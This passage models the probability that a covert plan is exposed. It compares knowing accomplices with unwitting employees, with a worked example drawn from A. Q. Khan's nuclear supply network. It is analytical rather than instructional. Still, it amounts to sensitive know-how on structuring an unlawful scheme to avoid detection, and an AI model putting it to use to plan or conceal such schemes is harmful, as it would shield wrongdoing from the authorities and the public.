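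The value of q determines how much looser that limit is. At the earlier illustrative rates of 2% for p and 0.05% for q, a workforce of 1,000 adds as much risk to the plan as 25 accomplices, so headcount still matters a good deal. If q is instead 6 in a million, the rough figure derived earlier from research on corporate fraud, one accomplice adds as much risk as about 3,400 employees, so headcount hardly matters.

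The risk of exposure also grows with how long people have to keep the secret. Five accomplices over ten years run the same risk as 50 over one year.

Khan's network had many suppliers who knew nothing, but the American list of people who knowingly helped has only 13 names. With p at 2% per person per year, 13 people would have about a one in five chance of keeping a secret for the six years between Libya's approach to Khan in 1997 and the seizure of the ship. The true risk of exposure could have been higher, since the list leaves out Tinner, for example, or lower, since Khan was a national hero in Pakistan and its government was reluctant to act against him.

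Total headcount can therefore be a misleading measure of how exposed a plan is. A gang of 60 knowing members has a 30% chance of lasting a year if p is 2%. A company with 5,000 unwitting employees and no openly unlawful tasks has a 97% chance if q is 6 in a million, but only an 8% chance if q is 0.05%. If the same company also needed 60 people to commit violence, its chance could be no better than the gang's, even if the other employees noticed nothing.
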